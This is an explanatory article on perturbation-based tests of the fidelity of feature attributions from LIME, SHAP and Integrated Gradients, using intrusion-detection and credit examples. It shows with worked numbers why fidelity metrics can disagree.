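# Measuring the fidelity of post-hoc explanations for tabular and network-traffic models with perturbation tests

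## What does a fidelity test of an explanation check?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a trained machine-learning model gave a particular output. A separate method produces it after training, usually as an attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to that output. A fidelity test measures how accurately the explanation describes what the model does, a property many papers call faithfulness. In the perturbation tests covered here, the tester changes some of the features, runs the model again and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

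An analyst who receives an alert from an intrusion-detection model wants to know what triggered it. If the attribution misidentifies what the model relied on, the analyst looks in the wrong part of the traffic.

### Tabular models and flow records

A tabular model takes one row of a table and returns a class or a score. In network monitoring, the row usually describes a flow. The Internet standard *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) defines a flow as the packets that pass an observation point during a time interval and share certain properties. Traditionally, these are the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports, and the transport protocol. Packets that share all five belong to one direction of one connection, and a monitoring device summarizes them in a single record.

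*Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) surveys 89 public datasets and lists the columns that most flow datasets share. These are the five identifying fields, the start time, the duration, the type of service, the number of packets, the number of bytes, and a field that combines the TCP flags of all the packets. TCP flags are one-bit signals in a packet's header. The SYN flag opens a connection, and an attacker can exhaust a server by sending SYN packets in bulk. Some datasets have only 10 to 15 columns, and others have more than 100. *Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets* (Sarhan and colleagues, 2021) proposes a common set of 43 numerical columns. The columns in a dataset constrain one another because they all summarise the same packets.

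Two conversions usually come before training. The protocol is a category, and one-hot encoding turns it into several columns, one per protocol, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. The numerical columns have very different ranges (a byte count may run into the millions while a ratio stays below 1), and min-max scaling brings them onto a common one. The documentation of scikit-learn's *MinMaxScaler*, part of a widely used Python library, gives the formula:

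scaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Min-max scaling uses the minimum and maximum from the training set. If training durations run from 0 to 120 seconds, a 12-second flow is scaled to 0.1. If the training set also included one 12,000-second flow, the same 12-second flow would be scaled to 0.001, because the scaling is linear and keeps outliers. A scaled value of zero represents the feature's smallest value in the training data, which may differ from the feature being absent.

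The model below is an illustration, small enough that a reader can check every number by hand. It gives each flow an attack score

s = 0.5p + 0.3y + 0.2(1 − d)

where p is the packet rate, y the SYN-flag ratio (the share of packets that carry the SYN flag) and d the duration, all scaled to 0–1. A score of at least 0.5 means "attack".

| Feature | Value in the record | Mean in the data |
|---|---|---|
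| Packet rate, p | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| SYN-flag ratio, y | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Duration, d | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The record is a short, fast flow full of SYN packets. Its score is 0.40 + 0.27 + 0.18 = 0.85, well inside the "attack" range. Real detectors seldom have a formula this easy to read, which is why people want explanation methods.

### How three common methods produce attributions

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the model near one record with a readable linear model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the method. LIME generates altered copies of the record, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The regression coefficients are the attribution. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed how the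 default software handles tables. It divides each feature's range into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. For each feature of each copy, it picks a bin at random, draws a value from that bin, and records a 1 if the original record falls in the same bin and a 0 if not. The regression uses these ones and zeros as inputs, so the attribution applies to ranges, such as "packet rate between 0.6 and 0.9". Apart from sampling noise, it depends only on which bins the record falls into. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that for a linear model, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and that features the model ignores get zero, up to sampling noise. For models that divide the input space into boxes, as decision trees do, they found artefacts that can mislead.

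SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's average output, the prediction one would make knowing none of the features. They then reveal the record's features one at a time and note how far the expected output moves at each step. The order matters whenever features interact or depend on one another, so the method averages over all orders. Written out for feature i among M features, the attribution is

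φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over the sets of features that leave out i, and v(S) is the expected output when one knows only the features in S. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so software estimates the sum. Kernel SHAP, for example, does it with a weighted regression much like LIME's, using weights that recover the Shapley values. A common shortcut for v(S) treats the features as independent and averages over values from the data. For a linear model with weights wᵢ this gives wᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ), so a feature that sits exactly at its mean gets zero however heavily the model weights it.

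Integrated Gradients needs a model with gradients, which in practice means a neural network. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one feature changes slightly, and taken at the record alone it can miss a feature completely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the case of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, though x is the whole reason the output is 1. Their remedy is to choose a baseline input x′, move in a straight line from it to the record x, and accumulate the gradient along the way:

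attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the record. They report that 20 to 300 gradient calls are enough for the approximation.

All three methods can run without error and still give different answers. One example is a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and record (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits the first input with the entire output of 1, whereas SHAP, which averages over the orders in which inputs can be added, gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised the example, say that preferring one method over the other is somewhat subjective. An analyst who gets two different attributions for one alert therefore needs a way to check them against the model.

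### Fidelity, plausibility and accuracy

Showing an explanation to an expert tests its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate this from fidelity in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Their companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be convincing even when the model is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful. Suppose an alert comes with a chart that ranks the SYN-flag ratio first. An analyst who has seen a SYN flood will find the chart convincing because it matches what they know about floods, even if the model never used that column.

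Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a fidelity test, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They extend the warning to studies of how well people work with explanations, using the example of a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every explanation was false. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, make a similar distinction using the term "persuasibility", and worry that pursuing user satisfaction produces explanations that persuade people without interpreting the system.

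The model's accuracy is also separate from the fidelity of its explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell postings about Christianity from postings about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out examples correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation would have scored poorly on a plausibility check, but it revealed that a highly accurate model was relying on irrelevant words.

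Something similar could easily happen with network traffic. Goldschmidt and Chudá note that dataset builders commonly label flows by the time of the attack and the addresses of the attacker and victim. A model given the addresses as inputs could score well by memorising one machine's address. A faithful explanation would then rank the address first, which would help the analyst see what the model relies on.

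A fidelity test also doesn't need the correct label. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human-provided labels because wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones, and wrong predictions are common in intrusion detection. Goldschmidt and Chudá give the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign flows. If there is one attack per hundred benign flows, the detector raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. A faithful explanation of a false alarm identifies whatever in the flow raised the model's score, and the test compares the explanation only with the model.

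A short list of numbers cannot reproduce a complicated model exactly, and Jacovi and Goldberg think strictly faithful explanations will probably never be found. They argue for treating fidelity as a matter of degree, as perturbation tests do by returning a number.

### The steps of a perturbation test

Published tests differ considerably in their details but share a basic structure. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rebuilt eight of them from the same three parts: a set of altered inputs, a rule for assessing the model's response to each, and a way of combining the assessments.

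The tester first picks a record and notes the model's output for it. For a classifier, this output is the score of the predicted class. The tester tracks that class's score throughout, even if the model assigns an altered record to another class. In the running example, the output is the attack score, 0.85.

Next the tester alters one or more features, usually chosen based on the explanation, and leaves the others alone. Suppose an attribution ranks packet rate first. The tester "removes" packet rate by setting p to 0 and runs the model on (0, 0.9, 0.1). The score falls by 0.40 to 0 + 0.27 + 0.18 = 0.45, and the model no longer labels the flow an "attack".

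The tester then has to decide what the explanation implies and compare that with the result. Shanklin and colleagues point out that an attribution can be read as a forecast of how far the score will move, as a ranking of the features, or as a way of picking out the few that matter. On the first reading, an attribution of 0.40 to packet rate, measured from a reference value of zero, matches the observed fall of 0.40 exactly, and an attribution of 0.05 misses badly. On the second, the fall supports the idea that packet rate matters but cannot show that it matters most, because no other feature has been removed yet. On the third, the fall is evidence that packet rate belongs among the chosen features. A tester can also disturb the features that the explanation leaves out, in which case the score should not change.

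Last, the tester combines results from many trials, because one removal from one flow is weak evidence. The test repeats the procedure over several sets of features, over many records and, where the replacement is random, over random draws. Most of the eight measures then average the results. Faithfulness correlation instead computes the correlation between the changes in score and the sums of the attributions for the altered features.

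Shanklin and colleagues show that, depending on these choices, measures with the same basic structure can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) stress in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that the value used to replace a removed feature also has a significant effect on the result.

One of the procedure's two assumptions is that features contribute separately to the output. Jacovi and Goldberg attribute this assumption to tests that erase features, but they do not endorse it. It fails for a model that returns the smaller of two inputs. For the record (1, 3), setting either input to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the two drops add up to 2. Dividing the output between the inputs as 1 and 0, or as two halves, does not correctly predict the effects of both removals.

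The other assumption is that "what the model does" means how its outputs depend on its inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation as one that reflects the model's reasoning process, but a perturbation test has access only to inputs and outputs. Two networks that return the same output for every input would therefore give the same test results, even if they compute those outputs differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this correct and require an attribution method to treat such networks alike. A perturbation test suits an analyst who wants to know which properties of a flow an alert depended on, but it is too weak for someone who wants to know which internal steps produced the alert, however many perturbations it uses.

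Even then, the cause of a poor score is hard to identify. Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the possible effects of a bad attribution method, a misbehaving model, and altering the data. For instance, a score may drop because the altered input resembles nothing in the training data. They therefore used axioms instead of such tests to guide the design of their method.

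## How are the main perturbation scores calculated, and why can they disagree?

In the running example, the original attack score is 0.85. Setting the packet rate to zero lowers the score by 0.40, while setting only the SYN-flag ratio to zero lowers it by 0.27. Setting only the duration to zero raises the score by 0.02, because the model treats short flows as suspicious.

Two attributions of this score make the tests easy to compare. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gives 0.40 to the packet rate, 0.27 to the SYN-flag ratio and −0.02 to the duration. SHAP, with the data averages as its baseline, gives the same features 0.15, 0.21 and 0.10. Both calculations are correct for this model, but SHAP ranks the SYN-flag ratio first instead of the packet rate.

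### Scores that use only the ranking

A deletion test removes features one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the model's score after each removal. A good ranking makes the score fall early. The result is the area under the curve of scores, and a smaller area is better. For M features, where s₀ is the original score and sₖ the score after k removals,

area = (s₀/2 + s₁ + … + sₘ₋₁ + sₘ/2) / M, with m = M

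The scores are 0.85, 0.45, 0.18 and 0.20 under the Integrated Gradients ranking, with an area of 0.385, and 0.85, 0.58, 0.18 and 0.20 under the SHAP ranking, with an area of 0.428.

An insertion test does the reverse, starting from a record in which every feature has its replacement value and restoring the features in ranked order. If the ranking is faithful, the score should rise early, so a larger area under the curve is better. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed both tests for images in 2018, blanking out pixels for deletion and starting from a blurred copy of the picture for insertion. A table row can't be blurred in this way, so the tester has to choose replacement values for both tests.

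DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that classify text, score a set of features instead of a whole order. If R is the set that the explanation names,

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning the model loses confidence without the named features, and low sufficiency, meaning the named features alone nearly reproduce the original score. Both formulas need a set of features, so an attribution must first be converted into one. DeYoung and colleagues take the top k words, where k is the average number that human annotators marked. They also average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. These percentages suit long documents, but 1% of a 43-column flow table is less than one column, so a tester needs different ones.

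Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for explanation methods on tabular data, nudge features instead of removing them. Their two scores are the prediction gap on important features (PGI) and on unimportant features (PGU):

PGI = average of |s(x) − s(x′)|, with a little Gaussian noise on the top k features

PGU = average of |s(x) − s(x′)|, with the noise on all the other features

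A faithful ranking should have high PGI and low PGU. Agarwal and colleagues calculate both for every k and report the area under each curve. Both formulas take absolute values, so they don't distinguish features that raised the score from those that lowered it. Because the noise is small, they depend on how steeply the score responds to a feature, and hardly at all on how much the feature contributed to this record's score. In the running example, the record's own values cancel out, leaving only the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

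Monotonicity is a pass-or-fail check, available in the AI Explainability 360 toolkit. It restores features from least to most important, and the explanation passes if the score never falls. A correct explanation can fail this check. In the running example, restoring the true duration at any step lowers the score by 0.02, so no order can pass.

### Scores that use the attribution values

Faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura proposed in 2020, treats the attributions as forecasts. The tester draws many random sets S of n features, replaces each set, and calculates

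correlation between s(x) − s(x without S) and the sum of φᵢ over the features i in S

where φᵢ is the attribution of feature i. The faithfulness estimate, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced in 2018, correlates each feature's attribution with the drop from removing that feature alone. With n = 1 and every feature included, the two scores coincide.

A correlation ignores scale. If someone multiplied the Integrated Gradients values by ten, the packet rate would appear to account for 4.0 of a score that cannot exceed 1, and the correlation would still be perfect. Infidelity penalises such errors. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as the average squared gap between the predicted and the actual change:

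infidelity = average over I of [ I·φ − (s(x) − s(x − I)) ]²

Here I is the list of amounts subtracted from the features, drawn from a distribution that the tester chooses. I·φ is the sum of each amount multiplied by its feature's attribution. Lower infidelity is better. If the test sets one feature at a time to zero, the Integrated Gradients values have an infidelity of 0, and multiplying those values by ten raises it to about 6.3.

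That calculation compares each attribution directly with the drop, which requires a small adjustment to the formula. The original formula uses rates, meaning the change in score per unit of the feature, and the rates 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 fit it exactly. A contribution of 0.40 for the packet rate does not fit, because the formula would multiply it by 0.8 and predict a drop of 0.32. Yeh and colleagues distinguish rates from contributions and recommend comparing them separately. A tester who overlooks the distinction will penalise a correct attribution for being in the wrong units.

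Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, use a weighted average instead:

F = Σ φⱼ |s(x) − s(x without j)| / Σ |φⱼ|

They average F over the dataset and take a higher value to mean greater faithfulness. In the running example, however, the exact attribution gets 0.34, while an attribution that gives everything to the packet rate gets 0.40. A weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the largest item, so leaving out the smaller contributors raises F.

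Surrogate methods such as LIME have a score of their own, the local fit, which rescales the weighted squared error of LIME's regression:

R² = 1 − Σ π(x′) (s(x′) − g(x′))² / Σ π(x′) (s(x′) − s̄)²

where g is the fitted linear model, π(x′) is the weight of the altered copy x′, and s̄ is the weighted average output. A value of 1 means that g reproduces the model on those copies, and 0 means that it does no better than a constant. R² uses g's coefficients and intercept, so the ranking alone is not enough to calculate it. A linear regression on the raw features would reach 1 in the running example. LIME's default for tables would fall short, because it reduces each feature to "same bin or not" and the score also varies within a bin.

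Subhash and colleagues describe measures of this kind as ordinary comparisons between two functions, not specific to explanations. They also call LIME optimal for infidelity, but this can be true only if the infidelity test uses the same perturbed copies and weights as LIME. Similarly, a high R² indicates a good fit only on the copies that LIME drew.

The table shows most of these scores for the two attributions. Replacement values are zero, and the noise for PGI and PGU has a standard deviation of 0.1. The last column is the random-ranking control, which averages each score over every way of shuffling the Integrated Gradients values among the three features. An explanation has to score better than this control.

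| Score | Uses | Better | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area | Ranking | Low | 0.385 | 0.428 | 0.525 |
| Insertion area | Ranking | High | 0.665 | 0.622 | 0.525 |
| Comprehensiveness, top feature | Ranking | High | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Sufficiency, top feature | Ranking | Low | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| PGI, top feature | Ranking | High | 0.040 | 0.024 | 0.027 |
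| PGU, top feature | Ranking | Low | 0.029 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| Monotonicity | Ranking | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Faithfulness correlation, n = 1 | Values | High | 1 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Infidelity, one feature at a time | Values | Low | 0 | 0.027 | 0.062 |

Integrated Gradients does well here partly because its attributions are measured from the same zeros that the tests use as replacement values. If the tests used the averages instead, SHAP's attributions would predict every drop exactly. PGI and PGU place SHAP below the shuffled control, while the other numerical scores in the table place it above.

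### How interactions separate the scores

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness cannot disagree about the running example. For any set of features, the two scores add up to 0.65, the difference between the record's score and the all-zero record's score, so improving one improves the other by the same amount. The two scores agree in this way for any model whose features contribute separately, but not when features interact.

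Suppose a detector uses two yes/no flags, one for whether the flow involves a blocklisted address and one for whether a packet header is malformed. It returns 1 if either flag is set, and both are set in the record being explained. An explanation that names only the address flag gets a perfect sufficiency score, because that flag alone keeps the output at 1. It also gets the worst possible comprehensiveness score, because the header flag keeps the output at 1 after the address flag is removed. If the detector required both flags, the same explanation would get the worst sufficiency score and a perfect comprehensiveness score.

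| Features named | Either flag triggers: sufficiency | Either flag triggers: comprehensiveness | Both flags needed: sufficiency | Both flags needed: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 0 (best) | 0 (worst) | 1 (worst) | 1 (best) |
| Both flags | 0 (best) | 1 (best) | 0 (best) | 1 (best) |

The other scores also work poorly for the either-flag detector. Removing one flag at a time never changes the output, so the faithfulness estimate is undefined because it has no variation to correlate. Infidelity with single removals is lowest when both flags get an attribution of zero, which an analyst would take to mean that nothing in the record caused the alert. SHAP attributes one half to each flag, which gives an infidelity of 0.25. The deletion test does not distinguish between the two possible orders, since both give the scores 1, 1, 0.

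DeYoung and colleagues intend comprehensiveness to show whether the explanation selected all the features the prediction needed, but Subhash and colleagues classify it as a check for false positives, meaning unimportant features that the explanation wrongly includes. The example fits the first reading better, because the explanation scores zero for leaving out the header flag. The address flag it includes is not a false positive, since that flag can trigger the alert by itself. When an explanation must name a fixed number of features, an unimportant one does lower the score by taking up a place, but an explanation of unlimited length could name every column without penalty.

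Similar conflicts occur with trained models. DeYoung and colleagues tested a classifier on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence may follow from the other, contradict it or do neither. They ranked the words by the model's attention weights, which control how much each word feeds into later steps. Attention beat random scores on comprehensiveness, 0.105 against 0.081, but did worse than random on sufficiency, where lower is better, 0.583 against 0.487. A tester could not have inferred one result from the other. LIME beat both attention and random scores on both measures, with 0.437 for comprehensiveness and 0.389 for sufficiency.

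Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a different explanation first. Their example is a record with four yes/no features, all set to 1, and a feature is removed by replacing its value with 0. The full record scores 20 (dividing all scores by 20 turns them into probabilities). Removing a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three attributions, using the top two features of each to calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

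| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The attribution 12, 3, 2, 1 exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, yet its top two features alone give a model score of only 1. Feature 1 matters a lot when the other three are present but very little when only feature 2 is. Infidelity, as set up here, uses only records with one feature missing, while the other two scores use records with two missing. The model is well behaved, in that setting another feature to 1 never lowers its score. The proof involves no random draws, so more data or computing time would not make the three scores agree.

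### How the perturbation favours certain explanations

Infidelity can disagree with itself, because the tester chooses the distribution of changes. Yeh and colleagues worked out which explanation minimises it for several choices:

- **Tiny changes to one feature at a time.** The best explanation is the gradient.
- **Setting one feature at a time to zero.** The best explanation gives each feature the drop that its own removal causes, a method known as occlusion or feature ablation.
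- **Setting random groups of features to zero, with the weights that Kernel SHAP uses.** The best explanation is the set of Shapley values.
- **Moving every feature to the baseline at once.** Any attribution with the right total is optimal, so giving 0.65 to the duration and nothing to the other two features would get a perfect score in the running example.

The choice among these distributions therefore largely determines which method wins. This is a problem when comparing existing methods, but Yeh and colleagues treat it as a strength because they can design new explanations by choosing a perturbation and solving for the best attribution.

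The OpenXAI results show the same effect, with SHAP looking only slightly better than random attributions. Agarwal and colleagues averaged PGI over 1,000 test records for a logistic regression on HELOC, a credit dataset. The plain gradient and LIME both scored 0.076, SHAP 0.045 and random attributions 0.039. On Adult Income, a dataset of census records, the gradient scored 0.124, LIME 0.126, SHAP 0.062 and random attributions 0.043.

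The more likely explanation is that SHAP and the test measure different things. In a logistic regression, small noise moves the output in proportion to a feature's weight, whereas SHAP measures the weight multiplied by the distance from a reference value. Gradient × Input, which multiplies the gradient by the feature's value and involves no sampling, scored almost the same as SHAP, at 0.046 and 0.062, so SHAP's sampling error is unlikely to be the main cause. Agarwal and colleagues also compared the explanations with the regression's coefficients, which they treated as the ground truth. This favours the same methods, because the coefficients are the feature weights. Integrated Gradients matched the coefficients perfectly, and it could do that for every record only if their version omits the usual multiplication by the distance from the baseline.

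Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. They trained logistic regression and two models that combine many decision trees, random forest and XGBoost, on 32 classification datasets. From each dataset they took, where possible, five records per class that all three models classified correctly and five that all three got wrong. They explained the predictions with LIME and Kernel SHAP, allowing each 200 altered samples per explanation, and with Feature Ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its mean and reports the change in output.

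They used two fidelity scores, the faithfulness estimate and selectivity. A higher faithfulness estimate is better, once the sign change in their tables is undone. Selectivity is a deletion test in which lower is better. They grouped the results into ten bands by the models' F1 score, a measure of classification performance that combines precision and recall. The table gives the range of the band averages.

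| Technique | Faithfulness estimate, correctly classified | Faithfulness estimate, misclassified | Selectivity, correctly classified | Selectivity, misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.30 to 0.63 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.21 to 0.53 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.31 to 0.62 |
| Feature Ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.79 to 0.99 | 0.28 to 0.64 | 0.30 to 0.64 |

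Feature Ablation's lead on the faithfulness estimate is weak evidence in its favour, because the method and the score both measure the effect of removing each feature alone. The score is the correlation between the attributions and these effects, so it would be exactly 1 if both used the same replacement values. Pereira and colleagues make this point and consider selectivity the fairer way to compare Feature Ablation with the other two methods.

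The techniques have similar selectivity scores, with averages that differ by at most about 0.04 within any band. For correctly classified records, Kernel SHAP has a better faithfulness estimate than LIME in all ten bands, but LIME has better selectivity in eight of them. Although the selectivity differences are small, they do not support Kernel SHAP's large lead in faithfulness estimate.

LIME's poor faithfulness estimates may also come from its settings. Pereira and colleagues used a narrow neighbourhood, with a kernel width of 0.1, and suggest that this may capture too little of the model's behaviour. They compare the three techniques only with one another, so we can't tell how a selectivity of 0.5 compares with that of a random ranking. For the best-performing models, selectivity drops to about 0.3. They take this to mean that removing features changed the output relatively little, which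 is puzzling because by their definition a lower value means closer agreement with the model.

### Can the use of an explanation settle the choice?

Shanklin and colleagues think that much of this disagreement is legitimate. The three parts from which they rebuild each score fit into one formula:

fidelity = 𝒜 over ω of ℓ(ω; s)

where ω is a comparison with an altered input, ℓ the assessment rule and 𝒜 the aggregation. This makes it possible to see exactly where two scores part. Comprehensiveness and the average drop along a deletion curve use the same assessment and the same aggregation, and differ only in which sets of features they remove. PGI and PGU differ in which features receive the noise and in whether a large change counts for or against the explanation.

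Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons the scores might disagree. Researchers might have different ideas of what fidelity is, make different errors in measuring the same quantity, or fill in an incomplete requirement differently. They favour the third reason. All the scores they rebuild use the model's outputs to evaluate an explanation, so the scores share one idea of fidelity. Each score also defines its own quantity exactly, so measurement error cannot account for the differences. However, the requirement that an explanation be accurate leaves open what the explanation means. For example, "the address flag" could mean that the alert depended on the flag or that the flag was enough to cause it. They argue that the choice between these meanings has to depend on the explanation's purpose.

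An analyst who wants to know whether an alert from the two-flag detector had adequate grounds needs to find only one flag, so sufficiency is the right test. An engineer who wants to stop the same false alarm from recurring has to deal with both flags, so they need comprehensiveness.

Shanklin and colleagues study a harder case, explaining why a lender rejected an applicant. US law requires the lender to state the principal reasons in a notice. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a version of Shapley values. Their procedure groups related features into factors, divides the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among the factors, and selects the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to ranking notices by a form of faithfulness correlation, and then examine whether the lending setting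 justifies two of the method's choices.

One choice is the reference profile with which the applicant is compared. The bank's illustration uses the 75th percentile of each predictor. The argument for a less favourable profile, close to the approval threshold, is that the notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant, and applicants need to learn where they fell short. Official guidance cited in support describes a comparison with applicants at or just above the passing score, but it also describes a comparison with all applicants and requires no single method.

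The other choice is how to treat factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule splits the 4 into two shares of 2, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

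Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail when either of two adverse factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one then changes nothing, so neither factor gets any credit, as in the two-flag problem. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting offers competing considerations but no rule, and they leave the assessment rule and the aggregation for future work. So even in a regulated setting with a written purpose, the context narrows one choice but does not yet determine the others.

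The four-feature proof shows that three scores can be calculated without error and still favour three different explanations, much as height and weight can rank the same people differently. Disagreement alone therefore does not establish that some fidelity metrics are "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", as Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2025), quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, concluded.

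Showing that a metric is unreliable requires separate evidence, such as its failure on cases with known answers. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) reports that PGU failed to distinguish genuine explanations from spurious ones in 7 of 10 tests, and PGI failed in 3 of 10. Having a good reason to measure what PGU was designed to measure does not make its scores accurate.

Letting context decide the score also leaves room for abuse, because a developer who has already seen the results can usually think of a purpose that justifies the most flattering score. Stating the purpose and choosing the score before running the test prevents most of this. Where the purpose leaves a choice open, as with joint effects in credit notices, the tester can report the result under each option. If an explanation wins under only one option, that is weak evidence that it is better.

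## What does a completeness test show?

Researchers use the word "completeness" for three properties. Additive completeness means that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the record and for a reference input. Coverage completeness means that a method returns a usable explanation for every possible input. The class-flip test counts an explanation as complete if changing its top features changes the predicted class. A method can do well on one and badly on another, so a completeness score is hard to interpret without knowing which property the tester measured.

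### Additive completeness

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, define additive completeness with the equation

Σ φⱼ = f(x) − average of f(X)

where f(x) is the model's output for the record and X stands for inputs from the baseline, which is a single input for Integrated Gradients and the training data for SHAP.

Both attributions of the running example satisfy the equation. The Integrated Gradients values of 0.40, 0.27 and −0.02 sum to 0.65, the difference between the record's score of 0.85 and the all-zero record's score. The SHAP values of 0.15, 0.21 and 0.10 sum to 0.46, the difference between the record's score and the average score of 0.39.

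Integrated Gradients and SHAP must both pass a completeness test, apart from approximation errors. At each point on the line that Integrated Gradients follows, the features' terms add up to the rate at which the output is changing, and accumulating that rate along the line gives the total change. In SHAP, the steps lead from the average output to the record's output whatever the order of the features, so their sum is always the same, and averaging over the orders preserves it.

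A correct sum therefore can't help a tester choose between the two methods. The test detects faults in the calculation that make the sum wrong, such as using too few steps along the line in Integrated Gradients, but it misses faults that don't change the sum. If a programming error swapped the attributions of the packet rate and the SYN-flag ratio, for example, the total would still be 0.65.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are nevertheless considered reliable partly because they satisfy additive completeness. Bilodeau and colleagues examined what a user can infer from methods that, like these two, are both complete and linear. They call a method linear if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, the method gives each feature the attribution it would get if that feature's function were the whole model.

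The difficulty arises even in a detector with one input. The three invented detectors below use only the packet rate p, and their outputs change linearly between the values shown. The record has p = 0.8, and the baseline is p = 0.

| Detector | p = 0 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 | Attribution of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| B | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
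| C | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0 |

When a model has only one feature, additive completeness requires that feature's attribution to equal the output at 0.8 minus the output at 0. Detectors A and B therefore get the same positive attribution, although a slightly higher packet rate raises A's output and lowers B's. So a positive attribution does not mean that increasing the feature increases the output. Detector C behaves identically to A near the record but gets an attribution of zero, so a zero attribution does not mean that the output is insensitive to the feature.

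Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival outcome.

Their main theorem generalises the example. Suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about a model, such as "the output rises with this feature near the record" and "the output falls". The user sees only the attribution. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method and any decision rule,

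specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already reaches the limit of 0.5 on both. The proof constructs a model for any combination of local behaviour and attribution value. Two models with opposite behaviour can therefore have the same attribution, as A and B do.

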